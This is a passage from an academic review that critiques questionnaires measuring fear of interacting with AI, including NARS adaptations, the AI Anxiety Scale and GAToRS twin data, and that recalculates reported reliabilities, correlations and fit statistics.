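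The evidence for avatar and chatbot versions is thin. Sikorski and colleagues cite two studies for avatars. Diana and colleagues used the ordinary NARS about robots, and avatars appeared only in their association test, where participants sorted pictures of avatars and humans. The study by Kodani and colleagues is about "lecturing robots", according to its title. For chatbots, Sikorski and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yang and colleagues of a spoken dialogue system. For AI, they cite "Park and Kim, 2024", but the only similar entry in their reference list is a paper by Park, Woo and Kim that developed a separate scale about AI at work. These citations give less support than they seem to for Sikorski and colleagues' argument that the NARS adapts well to other technologies.

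The protocol *Exploring Subjective Well-Being in Human-Machine Interaction* applies the NARS to "advanced production technologies" in factories. It leaves out the interaction subscale to keep the questionnaire short, so it does not measure fear of interaction.

The four versions that researchers have actually reworded differ in almost every respect:

| Version | Machine named | Statements | "Standing in front of a robot" | Scoring |
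|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koga and colleagues | AI | 14, later 8 | Being near an AI device | Three new groups |
| Kanero and colleagues | Voice assistant | 14 | Word swapped | Three original subscales |
| Sikorski and colleagues | AI | 11 | Dropped | Two subscales |
| Long and colleagues | Robot or AI | 11 | Kept for "a robot or AI" | One total |

### What the alphas mean

Sikorski and colleagues report an alpha of 0.83 for the interaction subscale and 0.73 for the subscale on human traits. Long and colleagues report 0.85 for their total score. All three values are acceptable or good by the usual standard.

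It is the highest mainly because that scale is longer. If the statements vary about equally, alpha and the number of statements, *k*, give the average correlation between statements:

average correlation = alpha / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × alpha)

For the six Polish interaction statements, the average correlation between statements is 0.83 / (6 − 5 × 0.83), or about 0.45. For the 11 statements that Long and colleagues used, it is 0.85 / (11 − 10 × 0.85), or 0.34. With only six statements and the same average correlation, their alpha would be about 0.76. Answers to their statements are therefore less strongly correlated with each other than answers to the Polish subscale, as expected for a score that covers more topics.

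Neither figure shows what the statements have in common. A general dislike of AI would make answers correlate just as fear would, so alpha could be high even if no respondent had ever been nervous about a chatbot.

### Interaction without a body

Few people who answered the interaction statements in the mid-2000s had talked with a robot, so nearly all were guessing. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn report cited by Sikorski and colleagues, however, 75 percent of knowledge workers said they used AI in their jobs. Krägeloh and colleagues think that most people have had more chances for memorable encounters with AI than with robots.

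Daily chatbot users can respond to "I would feel uneasy" from something closer to memory, while people who have never tried a chatbot must predict how they would feel. Researchers then average the two kinds of answer. The present-tense wording that Long and colleagues quote, "I feel very nervous", suits experienced users better, but people without that experience have no feeling to report.

It is also harder to say when a person is interacting with AI than with a robot. A meeting with the robot Robovie began when a person walked into the room. A chatbot user opens a window and can close it. Other AI systems filter email or score loan applications without anybody addressing them. A loan applicant may never learn that AI was involved, and only the scale's statement about machines making judgements comes close to describing her situation.

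A low interaction score can consequently describe very different people:

- A programmer uses a chatbot every day and has never felt nervous about it.
- An accountant was tense when her firm introduced one, but after six months she no longer thinks about it.
- A retired man says that he has nothing to do with AI, although it sorts his photographs and checks his bank payments for fraud.
- A student has never used a chatbot and assumes that it would be like a search engine.

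These four people's identical scores would not show the differences between them. The programmer would probably stay calm if a new system arrived, but the accountant might become tense again if it spoke aloud. The retired man might be upset to learn what his bank does. The student's answer is still a guess, much like those of the Japanese students in 2005.

Evidence about habit is limited. In the Japanese AI survey, people who used AI more often had only slightly less negative attitudes, with correlations of about −0.08. The survey took place in 2020 and gave assistants such as Siri as examples of AI, so the result may be different for chatbots. Kanero and colleagues found that attitudes stayed the same after a 15-minute lesson, but that is probably too short to form a habit. Long and colleagues asked only whether a person's organisation had introduced AI, and they acknowledge that not measuring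 individual use is a limitation.

Researchers could separate these cases by asking people how often they use AI, whether they were ever nervous about it and which system they had in mind. The Japanese and Swedish team asked what kind of AI people were thinking of. In Japan, those who pictured more autonomous systems were slightly less negative about concrete uses of AI (*r* = −0.14).

### What a sound adaptation would need

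A researcher who claims that a reworded subscale measures fear of interacting with AI should have four kinds of evidence. The table shows which of them the main studies provide. It includes a study in which Krägeloh and colleagues tested all 14 reworded NARS statements as candidates for a new questionnaire.

| Study | Interviews about the statements | Factor analysis | Comparison of robot and AI wordings | Link to felt anxiety |
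|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koga and colleagues | No | Yes, in Japan | No | No |
| Sikorski and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Long and colleagues | No | Only to check for bias in the answers | No | No |
| Krägeloh and colleagues | No | A related method | No | General anxiety only |

#### Interviews

In an item interview, a respondent reads a statement, explains what it means and says why they chose their answer. About two dozen interviews would show what people think an "AI device" is, and whether "paranoid" makes them think of fear or of privacy. For *Impacts of a Care Robotics Project on Finnish Home Care Workers' Attitudes*, a Finnish team did something similar with the robot version, discussing the questionnaire in eight focus groups of home care workers and testing it on 15 nursing students.

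None of the AI studies in the table did this. In the journal version of the American study, Krägeloh (2025) acknowledges that there were no formal interviews or structured expert panel. Sikorski and colleagues asked nine experts to judge some statements from their new scale about AI as a co-worker, but none from the NARS-AI-PL.

#### Factor analysis

Sikorski and colleagues used the item groups that an earlier team had found for robots. Their two subscales correlated at 0.66, high enough that a factor analysis of the AI version might have produced a single group.

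Long and colleagues ran factor analyses only to check whether people's habits in answering questionnaires had distorted the results. One analysis used all the individual statements about AI and self-control, the other trait they measured. They report only that its first factor accounted for 31.5 percent of the variation. In another, they combined the statements into bundles, called parcels, and found that negative attitudes toward AI were distinct from self-control. Neither result shows whether nervousness and worry about overreliance were separate from each other.

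Krägeloh and colleagues had 604 American adults rate 96 statements about AI in January 2024. They had taken 44 of these from the NARS and another robot questionnaire and reworded them with the help of ChatGPT. They then used Rasch analysis, which tests whether the answers to a set of statements fit a single underlying scale, and removed the statements that fitted worst. Eight of the 54 negative statements remained, and none was about feeling nervous when using AI or talking with it. The researchers count one of the eight as coming from the NARS, the statement about AI making judgements, but the statement about AI developing into living beings also matches one in the NARS.

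The result suggests that researchers should not add nervousness to worries about privacy, manipulation or harm to society and treat the sum as a measure of one thing. The statements about nervousness may still be good measures of fear. Many of the other candidate statements concerned those worries, and a good measure of fear could fit poorly among them.

#### Comparing the two wordings

To test measurement invariance between robots and AI, researchers could randomly assign half of a large sample to the robot wording and half to the AI wording, then run the same checks as for two countries. Without such a test, the Polish interaction subscale could show higher scores for AI than for robots simply because people know that children use chatbots. If that knowledge raised the average answer to each of the two statements about society by one point, the total would rise by two points even if people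 were no more nervous.

The Turkish study came closest to this design, since its two groups answered different wordings. But each group had only 50 people, and the common minimum of ten people per statement would have required 140. Koga and colleagues knew they could check their version against the robot version, but ran their survey first because they thought respondents would find a comparison study unappealing. Krägeloh and colleagues checked that their final statements worked alike for people of different ages, genders, education levels and regions, but these checks did not compare wordings.

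#### Felt anxiety

The most direct test would measure state anxiety just before or during an interaction, for example while someone waits for an AI system to phone. If the reworded subscale measures fear, high scorers should become more anxious than low scorers. They should also become more anxious than they do before a call from a human stranger. Otherwise, the subscale may only be measuring a dislike of phone calls.

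The nearest existing result is a correlation of 0.12 between the American questionnaire's negative subscale and people's general anxiety over the previous week. Krägeloh takes this as a sign that the questionnaire measures attitudes rather than anxiety, as intended. The correlation does not test the NARS interaction statements, because the questionnaire no longer included the ones about nervousness, and general anxiety is not the same as anxiety about AI. Krägeloh also notes that the study behind the Japanese AI version included no measure of distress. For robots, interaction scores correlated strongly with anxiety among the students about to meet Robovie. None of the AI versions has a comparable result, so the second premise, that the statements still measure fear after rewording, is an assumption for AI.

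## Fear of interaction and other worries about AI

The argument's third premise is that fear of interacting with AI differs from other worries about it. Two worries can differ in meaning and still usually occur in the same people, just as tall people usually have large feet. To support the premise, researchers therefore have to show that people who have one worry without the other are common enough for a questionnaire to measure the two worries separately.

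### Learning, jobs, control and humanlike machines

Wang and Wang, two researchers in Taiwan, developed the AI Anxiety Scale in 2019 using answers from 301 people. It has 21 statements in four parts, each statement rated from 1 to 7. The averages in the table come from the Chinese twin study *Born to Fear the Machine?*, in which 324 adults from Beijing filled in the scale.

| Part | Statements | Subject of the anxiety | Sample statement | Average |
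|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning about and using AI | "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" | 3.1 |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking over people's work | "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job" | 4.8 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Losing control of AI | "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may lead to robot autonomy" | 4.9 |
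| AI configuration | 3 | Humanlike machines | "I find humanoid AI techniques/products (e.g., humanoid robots) scary" | 3.7 |

People can have each of these worries without fearing interaction. A bookkeeper may dread an AI course because she expects to be the slowest in the room, but chat happily with the assistant on her phone. Because the statement about jobs mentions "someone's job", a retired man could strongly agree with it out of worry for his grandchildren. An engineer who tests AI systems all day may worry a good deal about people losing control of them, perhaps because she knows them well. A factory worker who is relaxed around robot arms and chatbots may still shudder at a robot with a human face.

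The parts about learning and humanlike machines are closest to fear of interaction because both concern how a person feels when dealing with the technology. The Beijing adults scored below the midpoint of 4 on both, but well above it on the parts about jobs and control. A total score doesn't show this difference, and a total NARS score has the same limitation.

The names of the scale's parts have also misled researchers. "AI configuration" refers to humanlike machines, but *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* describes it as anxiety about operating, configuring and maintaining AI systems, and *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* describes it as concern about AI systems malfunctioning. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis, treats "sociotechnical blindness" as people's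 lack of knowledge about AI. Readers who rely on these descriptions would misinterpret a high score. The scale's usual abbreviation, AIAS, is also ambiguous. A four-statement measure of general attitudes is abbreviated AIAS-4, and *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* introduces a separate questionnaire about using AI in academic writing under the same name.

#### A very reliable total

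The artificial intelligence anxiety scale has high internal consistency. Yıldırım, Gündüz and Şahin (2026), in *Reliability generalization of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, pooled 15 studies with 4,975 people and found an alpha of 0.949 for the original version. An adapted version had an alpha of 0.878 across ten studies with 3,407 people. Alpha for the original version was generally high, but it differed significantly between countries and between fields of study.

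The scale's alpha of 0.949 is high in large part because the scale is long. That alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.47 between statements. Six statements correlated that strongly on average would have an alpha of 0.84, similar to the 0.83 of the reworded Polish interaction subscale.

A high alpha for the whole scale also does not guarantee that each subscale is reliable. In the study of nursing students, alpha was 0.923 for the whole scale but only 0.473 for the eight statements about learning, which implies an average correlation of 0.10 among them. Those students' learning scores would be a poor basis for conclusions about fear.

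### Dislike and distrust

A general attitude toward AI is an overall judgement for or against it. The ATTARI-12 measures this as a single score, using 12 statements about thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Half of them are negative, such as "I have strong negative emotions about AI." A novelist might agree with that statement because companies trained AI on her books, but not be nervous about using it. An enthusiast could get the most favourable score and still become tongue-tied when a machine speaks to him.

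The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 20 statements and scores positive and negative attitudes separately. Krägeloh criticises it for including statements that may express anxiety more than attitude, such as "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence". But this statement is about future uses of AI, so a person could agree with it because they fear autonomous weapons and still feel comfortable asking a chatbot for a recipe.

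Distrust can look like fear of interaction. Schepman and Rodway (2023), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, found that people who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes toward AI, while people who were more trusting in general had more positive views of its benefits. For example, a woman may refuse to discuss her health with a chatbot because she distrusts the company that stores the conversation. A credible promise to delete her data might help, but reassurance about the chatbot's manner would not.

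The ATAI, a five-statement questionnaire, has a three-statement subscale named "fear" that covers, among other things, AI causing job losses and destroying humankind. Someone who calmly expects both would score high without being afraid of talking to AI. The subscale is also too short to be very reliable. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* (Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas of 0.66 for fear and 0.65 for acceptance in a sample of 205 German-speaking adults.

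Nagel and colleagues found that people without psychological symptoms scored lower on this fear subscale, so general distress may contribute to the fear. But in Krägeloh's American survey, general anxiety over the previous week correlated with positive attitudes toward AI (*r* = 0.29) at least as strongly as with negative ones (0.12). Anxious people seem to have had somewhat stronger views of both kinds. The positive and negative subscales correlated at only −0.29, so many people think AI is both useful and dangerous, and a lack of enthusiasm doesn't reliably indicate fear.

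People who are anxious about AI don't always dislike it. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, Sivenas (2025) studied 109 Greek pupils aged 16 who used ChatGPT in class for eight hours. Most had never used generative AI before. They reported moderate anxiety about learning AI and more worry about jobs, but their anxiety was essentially unrelated to their attitudes toward AI. Perhaps some pupils who found AI impressive also expected it to take their future jobs.

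### Human uniqueness and human judgement

Belief in human uniqueness is the belief that only humans have human nature and that robots could never be fundamentally like them. Piçarra developed a six-statement scale to measure this belief. Juranek and Pochwatko (2026) used the Polish version in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*. They list traits that earlier studies linked to the belief, including religiosity and interest in science fiction.

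In the Polish data, people with a stronger belief in human uniqueness had more negative attitudes toward interacting with robots (*r* = 0.47). The belief could have had the opposite effect, because someone who is certain that machines have no inner life may talk to a chatbot calmly, while someone who suspects that it is conscious may feel watched. The correlation between belief in human uniqueness and negative attitudes toward robots with human traits was almost the same, at 0.49. If the belief mainly made people object to machines that imitate humans, this second correlation should have been clearly higher than the first.

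Some people also prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The closest NARS statement is about hating the idea of robots or AI making judgements. A patient might use a chatbot every evening to understand her illness but insist that a doctor choose the treatment. She objects to a machine making that decision, and would object just as much if she never had to interact with it.

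Schepman and Rodway found that introverts had more positive attitudes toward AI, and they think the likely reason is algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Shy people might also be drawn to AI because they find a machine easier to talk to than a person. *A Double-Edged Algorithm Attitude* (2026) treats algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion as possible influences on students' anxiety about learning AI, which makes sense only if these preferences are distinct from the anxiety.

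### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, up to a point. Robots that look almost human are unsettling, and Mori called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. The AI Anxiety Scale's statement about finding humanoid products scary comes close to describing this effect. Researchers have since extended the idea to machines with humanlike minds, as Grundke (2024) explains, so a chatbot without a face might also unsettle people.

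The uncanny valley concerns particular machines, whereas fear of interaction is supposed to be a person's tendency to feel uneasy with machines in general. Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, tested whether the two are related. They showed 72 people, mostly students, photographs of 30 robots and 30 humans for up to 12 seconds each. Participants could press a key to remove a picture early and afterwards rated how eerie it was.

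The photographs produced a clear uncanny valley:

| Photographs | Average eeriness | Removed early |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical-looking robots | 2.5 | 30% |
| Robots with mismatched features, such as a human head on a metal body | 6.1 | 46% |
| Robots easily mistaken for humans | 3.6 | 32% |
| Ordinary people | 1.3 | 37% |

Participants often removed pictures because they were bored, which explains why pictures of ordinary people did worse than pictures of mechanical robots. When participants removed pictures of the mismatched robots, they said it was because they were unnerved about half the time, compared with 8 percent of the time for mechanical robots.

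Participants then filled in the NARS. Strait and colleagues calculated 48 correlations between NARS scores, including those on the interaction subscale, and reactions to the robots. None was statistically significant, though with 72 people a correlation of 0.23 would have been. The study could easily have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one should have shown up in at least one of the 48 correlations. People who said they would be nervous around robots were apparently not much more disturbed by the eerie ones than other participants were.

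In a larger study, *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, MacDorman and Entezari (2015) showed at least 489 people videos of androids. Neurotic and anxious people were more sensitive to the uncanny valley, and so were religious fundamentalists, whose sensitivity seemed to depend partly on their attitudes toward robots. Disgust at reminders that humans are animals, which has little to do with technology, also predicted sensitivity. So the uncanny valley may overlap with negative attitudes toward robots, but it probably also draws on disgust, and someone could feel it strongly and still be comfortable with voice assistants.

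### Personal unease and societal worry in Chinese twins

The General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS) separates fear of interaction from societal worry more cleanly than the NARS does. Its four subscales, of five statements each, measure positive and negative attitudes at the personal and societal levels. HRI Scale Database's *General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)* (2024) gives the scale a rating of 100 percent, compared with 69 percent for the NARS.

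The personal negative subscale includes the NARS statement about a job with robots and a statement similar to the NARS one about standing in front of a robot. It also includes "Robots scare me", which expresses fear more directly than any NARS statement. But the subscale doesn't measure only fear, since a person could dislike being touched by a robot without being afraid of it. The societal negative subscale covers laziness, lost jobs, less contact between people, and the need for monitoring and regulation.

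In *Born to Fear the Machine?*, Tan, He and colleagues used both negative subscales with 162 pairs of twins aged 25 to 35, 98 identical and 64 fraternal. On a scale from 1 to 7, personal unease about robots averaged 3.07 and societal worry 5.50. If the scores followed bell curves, about one person in seven scored above the midpoint for personal unease and about 19 in 20 did for societal worry.

The gap does not prove that the two are separate. A class may average 90 percent on an easy arithmetic test and 50 percent on a hard one even though both test the same skill. Some of the societal statements are very easy to agree with. Many roboticists, for example, would accept the statement that robotics needs close monitoring.

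The correlation between the two subscales is better evidence. It is 0.16, so they share under 3 percent of their variation. Because twins resemble each other and so are not independent observations, Tan and colleagues also repeatedly picked one twin at random from each pair and recalculated the correlation, which gave 0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.05. But this resemblance mostly makes a correlation look more certain than it is, without making it larger, so the average over many random picks should have stayed close to 0.16. It's unclear why it fell so far, but both figures are low.

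Other correlations in the study are also strangely low. People who felt an affinity with robots, agreeing for example that they would feel relaxed with one at home, should have had much less personal unease, but the correlation was only −0.20. Societal worry about robots was practically unrelated to anxiety about losing control of AI (0.04), although the two seem to have a lot in common. If even near-opposites barely correlate in these data, the low correlation between personal and societal worry is weaker evidence that they are separate.

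#### How the genetic estimates work

Tan and colleagues estimated that genes account for 27 percent of the variation in personal unease and 32 percent of the variation in societal worry. These figures describe differences among the people studied, so they don't mean that 27 percent of any one person's unease is genetic.

Twin studies rely on identical twins sharing all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their upbringing to the same extent, then:

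identical-twin correlation = genes + shared upbringing

fraternal-twin correlation = ½ × genes + shared upbringing

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half the genetic share, so doubling the difference gives the estimate.

For personal unease, the paper reports 0.42 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. These figures fit the genetic estimates if they describe the reliability of each pair's average score, which is higher than the correlation between the twins. They cannot be ordinary correlations, because the genetic estimates imply a lower figure for identical twins. A reliability of *R* converts to an ordinary correlation of *R* / (2 − *R*), giving 0.27 and 0.18. Doubling the difference of 0.09 gives a genetic share of 18 percent. Shared upbringing accounts for another 9 percent and everything else for 73 percent.

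The researchers' models use the same logic but fit all the data at once. The table shows three of these models for personal unease, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Genes | Shared upbringing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 16% (0–43) | 10% (0–37) | 74% (57–91) |
| No shared upbringing | 27% (10–43) | – | 73% (57–90) |
| No genes | – | 23% (8–37) | 77% (63–92) |

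The estimate of 27 percent comes from the second model. Tan and colleagues preferred it because leaving out shared upbringing simplified the model and hardly affected the fit. But leaving out genes gave almost exactly the same fit. Twins resemble each other, but the data don't establish whether this is because of their genes or because they grew up together. In the model that includes both, the interval for the genetic contribution starts at zero.

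The genetic estimate for societal worry is also uncertain. It is 32 percent, with an interval from 0 to 47 percent in the full model. A model without genetic effects, in which shared upbringing accounts for 26 percent of the variation, did not fit significantly worse (*p* = 0.27).

The direct comparison of identical and fraternal twins is also inconclusive. Tan and colleagues report no significant difference for personal unease (*p* = 0.116), but fitted genetic models anyway because identical twins were more alike on several other measures. Their *p*-value matches a calculation that counts 322 individual twins instead of 161 pairs. Counting pairs and using the converted correlations raises the *p*-value to about 0.28. The same changes raise the *p*-value for societal worry from 0.006 to about 0.11, so neither difference is significant.

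Fraternal twins were more alike than identical twins in their anxiety about learning AI and about humanlike machines. Genes cannot produce that pattern, so it is probably due to chance in such a small sample. These are the two parts of the AI Anxiety Scale closest to fear of interaction, and the study found no evidence that genes influence either.

"Everything else" includes experiences that only one twin had, such as a job with robots, as well as measurement error. Personal unease had an alpha of 0.70, so error may account for around 30 percent of the variation in its scores. A longer questionnaire would reduce this error and might raise the estimated genetic share.

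#### Links with personality

Personal unease was slightly higher among people with high victim sensitivity, a tendency to react strongly to being treated unfairly (*r* = 0.15). Tan and colleagues estimate that genes account for about 74 percent of this very small correlation. They suggest that people who are alert to exploitation also see AI as a threat, perhaps because of how their brains respond to danger, but they did not measure brain activity or particular genes.

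Anxiety about losing control of AI was instead higher among people who gave authority more moral importance (*r* = 0.23). The importance they gave authority was almost unrelated to personal unease (−0.03), and victim sensitivity had little relationship with anxiety about control (0.06). This is modest evidence that the two worries have different sources.

The genetic estimates alone are weak evidence on whether personal and societal worry are separate. The same genes could influence both, or different genes could account for similar shares of the variation in each. To find out, researchers would have to test whether one twin's personal unease predicts the other twin's societal worry, and does so better among identical twins than among fraternal twins. Tan and colleagues ran such analyses for the links with personality, but not for personal and societal worry.

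### How much the worries overlap

Fear of interaction seems to overlap much more with other worries about AI in the Polish data. Juranek and Pochwatko gave 332 adults the Polish NARS, the AI Anxiety Scale and the ATTARI-12. Negative attitudes toward interaction with robots (NATIR) correlated at 0.80 with total AI anxiety, at 0.71 with negative attitudes toward robots with human traits, and at −0.72 with favourable attitudes toward AI. A correlation of 0.80 is close to the highest we could expect from two imperfect questionnaires, even if they measured the same thing.

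Some of this overlap is built into the questionnaires. NATIR contains two statements about societal worry, and nearly all the statements on both scales are negative, so a habit of agreeing would raise both scores. Careless answers may also have added to the overlap. On one recruitment platform, 42 percent of people failed a simple attention check. The researchers excluded them, but the average participant still answered more than 50 statements in under seven minutes.

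The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their size. The table shows how NATIR correlates with each part of the AI Anxiety Scale. The last column, calculated from the published correlations, gives each correlation after controlling for general attitude toward AI.

| Part of the AI Anxiety Scale | Correlation with NATIR | With general attitude held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike machines | 0.78 | 0.60 |
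| Learning | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Job replacement | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Losing control of AI | 0.60 | 0.39 |

For losing control of AI, the calculation uses its correlations with NATIR (0.60) and general attitude (0.51), and the correlation between NATIR and general attitude (0.72). The last two are negative, but their signs cancel out:

(0.60 − 0.72 × 0.51) / √((1 − 0.72²) × (1 − 0.51²)) = 0.39

NATIR correlates more strongly with anxiety about dealing with a machine oneself than with worries about jobs and control. Its correlation is 0.78 with anxiety about humanlike machines and 0.60 with worry about control, a gap too large to be due to chance in a sample of 332 people. The remaining correlations also suggest that general dislike of AI does not fully explain the link between NATIR and AI anxiety, though a habit of agreeing with negative statements could explain some of the rest.

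The Japanese survey falls between the Chinese and Polish results. The interaction and social-influence subscales of the NARS correlated at 0.40, but measurement error makes this figure too low. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two alphas gives an estimate for perfectly reliable scales:

0.40 / √(0.756 × 0.647) = 0.57

The two attitudes would then share about a third of their variation, twice as much as the raw correlation suggests. The same correction raises the Chinese correlation only from 0.16 to 0.22, so unreliable answers alone cannot explain why the studies' results differ. The Chinese sample covered a narrow age range, while the Polish participants were aged 18 to 78. The questionnaires also differed, and the societal subscale of the GAToRS contains several statements that a person who likes robots could agree with.

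Fear of interaction and societal worry are best treated as related but distinct. People with one are more likely to have the other, but in the Japanese and Chinese data many people must have scored high on only one. The third premise is therefore reasonable for worries about jobs and human control, provided that the questionnaire, unlike the Polish NARS, keeps them out of its measure of fear.

The premise is much weaker for general dislike of AI, anxiety about learning it and unease about humanlike machines. The Polish scores barely distinguish these from negative attitudes toward interaction, though it is easy to imagine people who have only one of them. To separate the effects of fear and dislike, researchers would also have to measure general attitudes and check whether fear still predicts willingness to work with AI among people who like AI equally.

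## Fear of interaction and willingness to work with AI

The fourth premise holds that fear of interaction makes people less willing to work with AI. If so, more fearful people should at least report being less willing. The most direct test is the Polish study in which Sikorski and colleagues gave students the reworded interaction subscale together with statements about AI at work.

### AI as a co-worker in Poland

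In February and March 2025, the researchers recruited students through slides before lectures, student groups on Facebook and LinkedIn, and university email. They received 316 responses and kept 296 after excluding non-students and people over 31. The participants came from 24 institutions and were 21 years old on average.

Each student filled in reworded versions of the interaction subscale (NATIR), the subscale on human traits (NARHT) and the scale for belief in human uniqueness. They also rated from 1 to 7 eight statements about generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures or sound. The researchers ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and kept the four statements that grouped together. They named the resulting scale Attitudes to Generative AI as Work Associate (AGAWA).

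| AGAWA statement, in short | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Companies that use generative AI will soon have an advantage over those that don't | A prediction about business |
| Companies should use it as much as they legally can | Company policy |
| It will support me in my own work | Usefulness |
| I have no moral objection to using it as an aid at work | Moral approval |

A person's score is the average of the four ratings. The students' mean score was 4.30 (standard deviation 1.41), slightly more favourable than the midpoint.

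As the researchers had predicted, all three worries went with a less favourable attitude, and with each other:

| | Attitude (AGAWA) | Fear of interaction | Unease about humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of interaction (NATIR) | −0.56 | | |
| Unease about humanlike AI (NARHT) | −0.44 | 0.66 | |
| Belief in human uniqueness | −0.23 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A correlation of −0.56 is large for research on attitudes. Interaction scores account for about 32 percent of the variation in AGAWA scores, and a student one standard deviation more fearful than another would typically score about 0.8 points lower on the seven-point scale. A habit of agreeing with everything cannot explain the correlation, because it would raise scores on both questionnaires and make the correlation look weaker than it is.

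### Which of the three worries matters

Because the three worries overlap, one of them might explain the others' correlations with attitude. Sikorski and colleagues compared the three correlations and concluded that the emotional side of contact with AI matters more than the sense of human uniqueness, but they didn't test whether each worry still predicts attitude when the others are held constant. This can be calculated from the published correlations. The results below come from that calculation and do not appear in the paper.

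A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related among people who are equal on a third. For attitude (A) and unease about humanlike AI (H), with fear of interaction (F) held constant, the formula is:

partial correlation = (*r*AH − *r*AF × *r*HF) / √((1 − *r*AF²) × (1 − *r*HF²))

The product *r*AF × *r*HF is the correlation that attitude and unease would have if fear were the only thing connecting them. Here it is −0.562 × 0.661, or −0.37. The observed correlation is −0.435, so fear leaves only −0.06 unexplained. The denominator, 0.62, rescales this remainder because people who are equally fearful differ less in attitude and in unease. Dividing −0.06 by 0.62 gives about −0.10.

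| Relationship with attitude | Held constant | Before | After | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unease about humanlike AI | Fear of interaction | −0.44 | −0.10 | −0.21 to 0.01 |
| Belief in human uniqueness | Fear of interaction | −0.23 | +0.07 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| Fear of interaction | Unease about humanlike AI | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.50 to −0.31 |

Among students with equal interaction scores, those who objected to humanlike AI had only slightly less favourable attitudes, and belief in human uniqueness made no clear difference. Interaction scores were still related to attitude, only somewhat less strongly, when the other two worries were held constant. Fear of interaction alone explained 32 percent of the variation in attitude, and adding the other two worries raised this to only 33 percent.

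The subscale on humanlike AI is less reliable than the interaction subscale (0.73 against 0.83), which could have weakened its correlations. But correcting for measurement error moves its partial correlation even closer to zero, to about +0.04, while the partial correlation for fear of interaction remains −0.47.

This makes the interaction subscale the best predictor of the three, but it doesn't show that fear is the best predictor, because the subscale may also partly measure dislike. The study had no measure of general attitude toward AI to separate the two. Juranek and Pochwatko found a correlation of −0.72 between the robot version of the subscale and favourable attitudes toward AI. Using that figure, if AGAWA scores correlated at 0.60 with the same attitudes, holding general attitude constant would shrink the interaction subscale's correlation with AGAWA from −0.56 to about −0.23. At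 0.78, it would disappear. Nobody has given all three questionnaires to the same people, so the true figure is unknown.

### What the AGAWA scale measures

None of the four AGAWA statements is about being willing to work with AI. The translator who uses a chatbot all day and her brother who hands the phone to someone else might answer them like this:

| AGAWA statement, in short | Translator | Brother |
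|---|---|---|
| Companies that use AI will have an advantage | 7 | 6 |
| Companies should use it as much as they can | 1 | 4 |
| It will support me in my work | 7 | 5 |
| I have no moral objection | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 4.0 | 5.5 |

One woman already works with AI and gets a neutral score. One man would struggle with a voice assistant on his desk but scores well above the average student.

The four statements have an alpha of 0.80, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5. Students who expected AI to be useful also tended to approve of it morally and to want companies to use it. But we can't tell from the total score which of these opinions fearful students lacked. They may have expected less help from AI or had more moral objections, and an employer would respond to those differently.

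The scale also barely covers jobs. Three of the eight original statements were about AI threatening the student's future job, replacing knowledge workers and overtaking human intelligence. The researchers dropped them because they did not group with the other statements and were only weakly correlated with each other (alpha below 0.5), although the researchers' definition of a negative attitude includes fears about the labour market. The study therefore did not test whether fear of interaction predicts attitudes better than worry about losing one's job.

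#### A fit that belongs to another model

Sikorski and colleagues report that a confirmatory factor analysis supported the four-statement scale, with a chi-square of 38.1 and an RMSEA of 0.0614, but these figures cannot come from a model with one factor and four statements.

The reason lies in the model's degrees of freedom, the number of facts in the data minus the number of quantities that the model estimates. Four statements have four variances and six covariances, ten facts in all. A one-factor model estimates four loadings and four amounts of error, which leaves two degrees of freedom. RMSEA depends on chi-square, the degrees of freedom (df) and the number of people (N):

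RMSEA = √((chi-square − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

With two degrees of freedom and 296 people, a chi-square of 38.1 would give an RMSEA of about 0.25, which is a very poor fit. An RMSEA of 0.0614 would require about 18 degrees of freedom, which is also consistent with the reported *p*-value of 0.004.

The researchers probably tested all eight statements at once. A model has exactly 18 degrees of freedom if the four AGAWA statements form one group, the three about jobs and human intelligence form another, and the last statement stands alone. If they tested this model, the result mildly supports keeping AGAWA separate from worries about being replaced. The support is only mild because they tested the grouping on the same answers they derived it from.

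#### Who took part

Of the 296 students, 71 percent studied psychology (114), the humanities (49) or education (47). Only 38 studied engineering and 19 natural sciences. Many were therefore preparing for work with people or texts, and most were probably guessing how AI would fit into a career they hadn't started. The relationship could be weaker or stronger among accountants who have used AI for two years. Sikorski and colleagues plan to extend the research to knowledge workers and other countries.

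AGAWA has also been suggested for use in recruitment, since it takes about a minute. Based on its reliability and standard deviation, the typical error in one person's score is about 0.6 points, so an applicant who scores an average 4.3 could easily have a true score of 3.7 or 4.9. Applicants would also have little trouble guessing which answers a company that uses AI wants.

### Anxiety in models of technology acceptance

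Researchers have predicted who will use new technology since long before generative AI, usually with one of two models, and AGAWA borrows from both.

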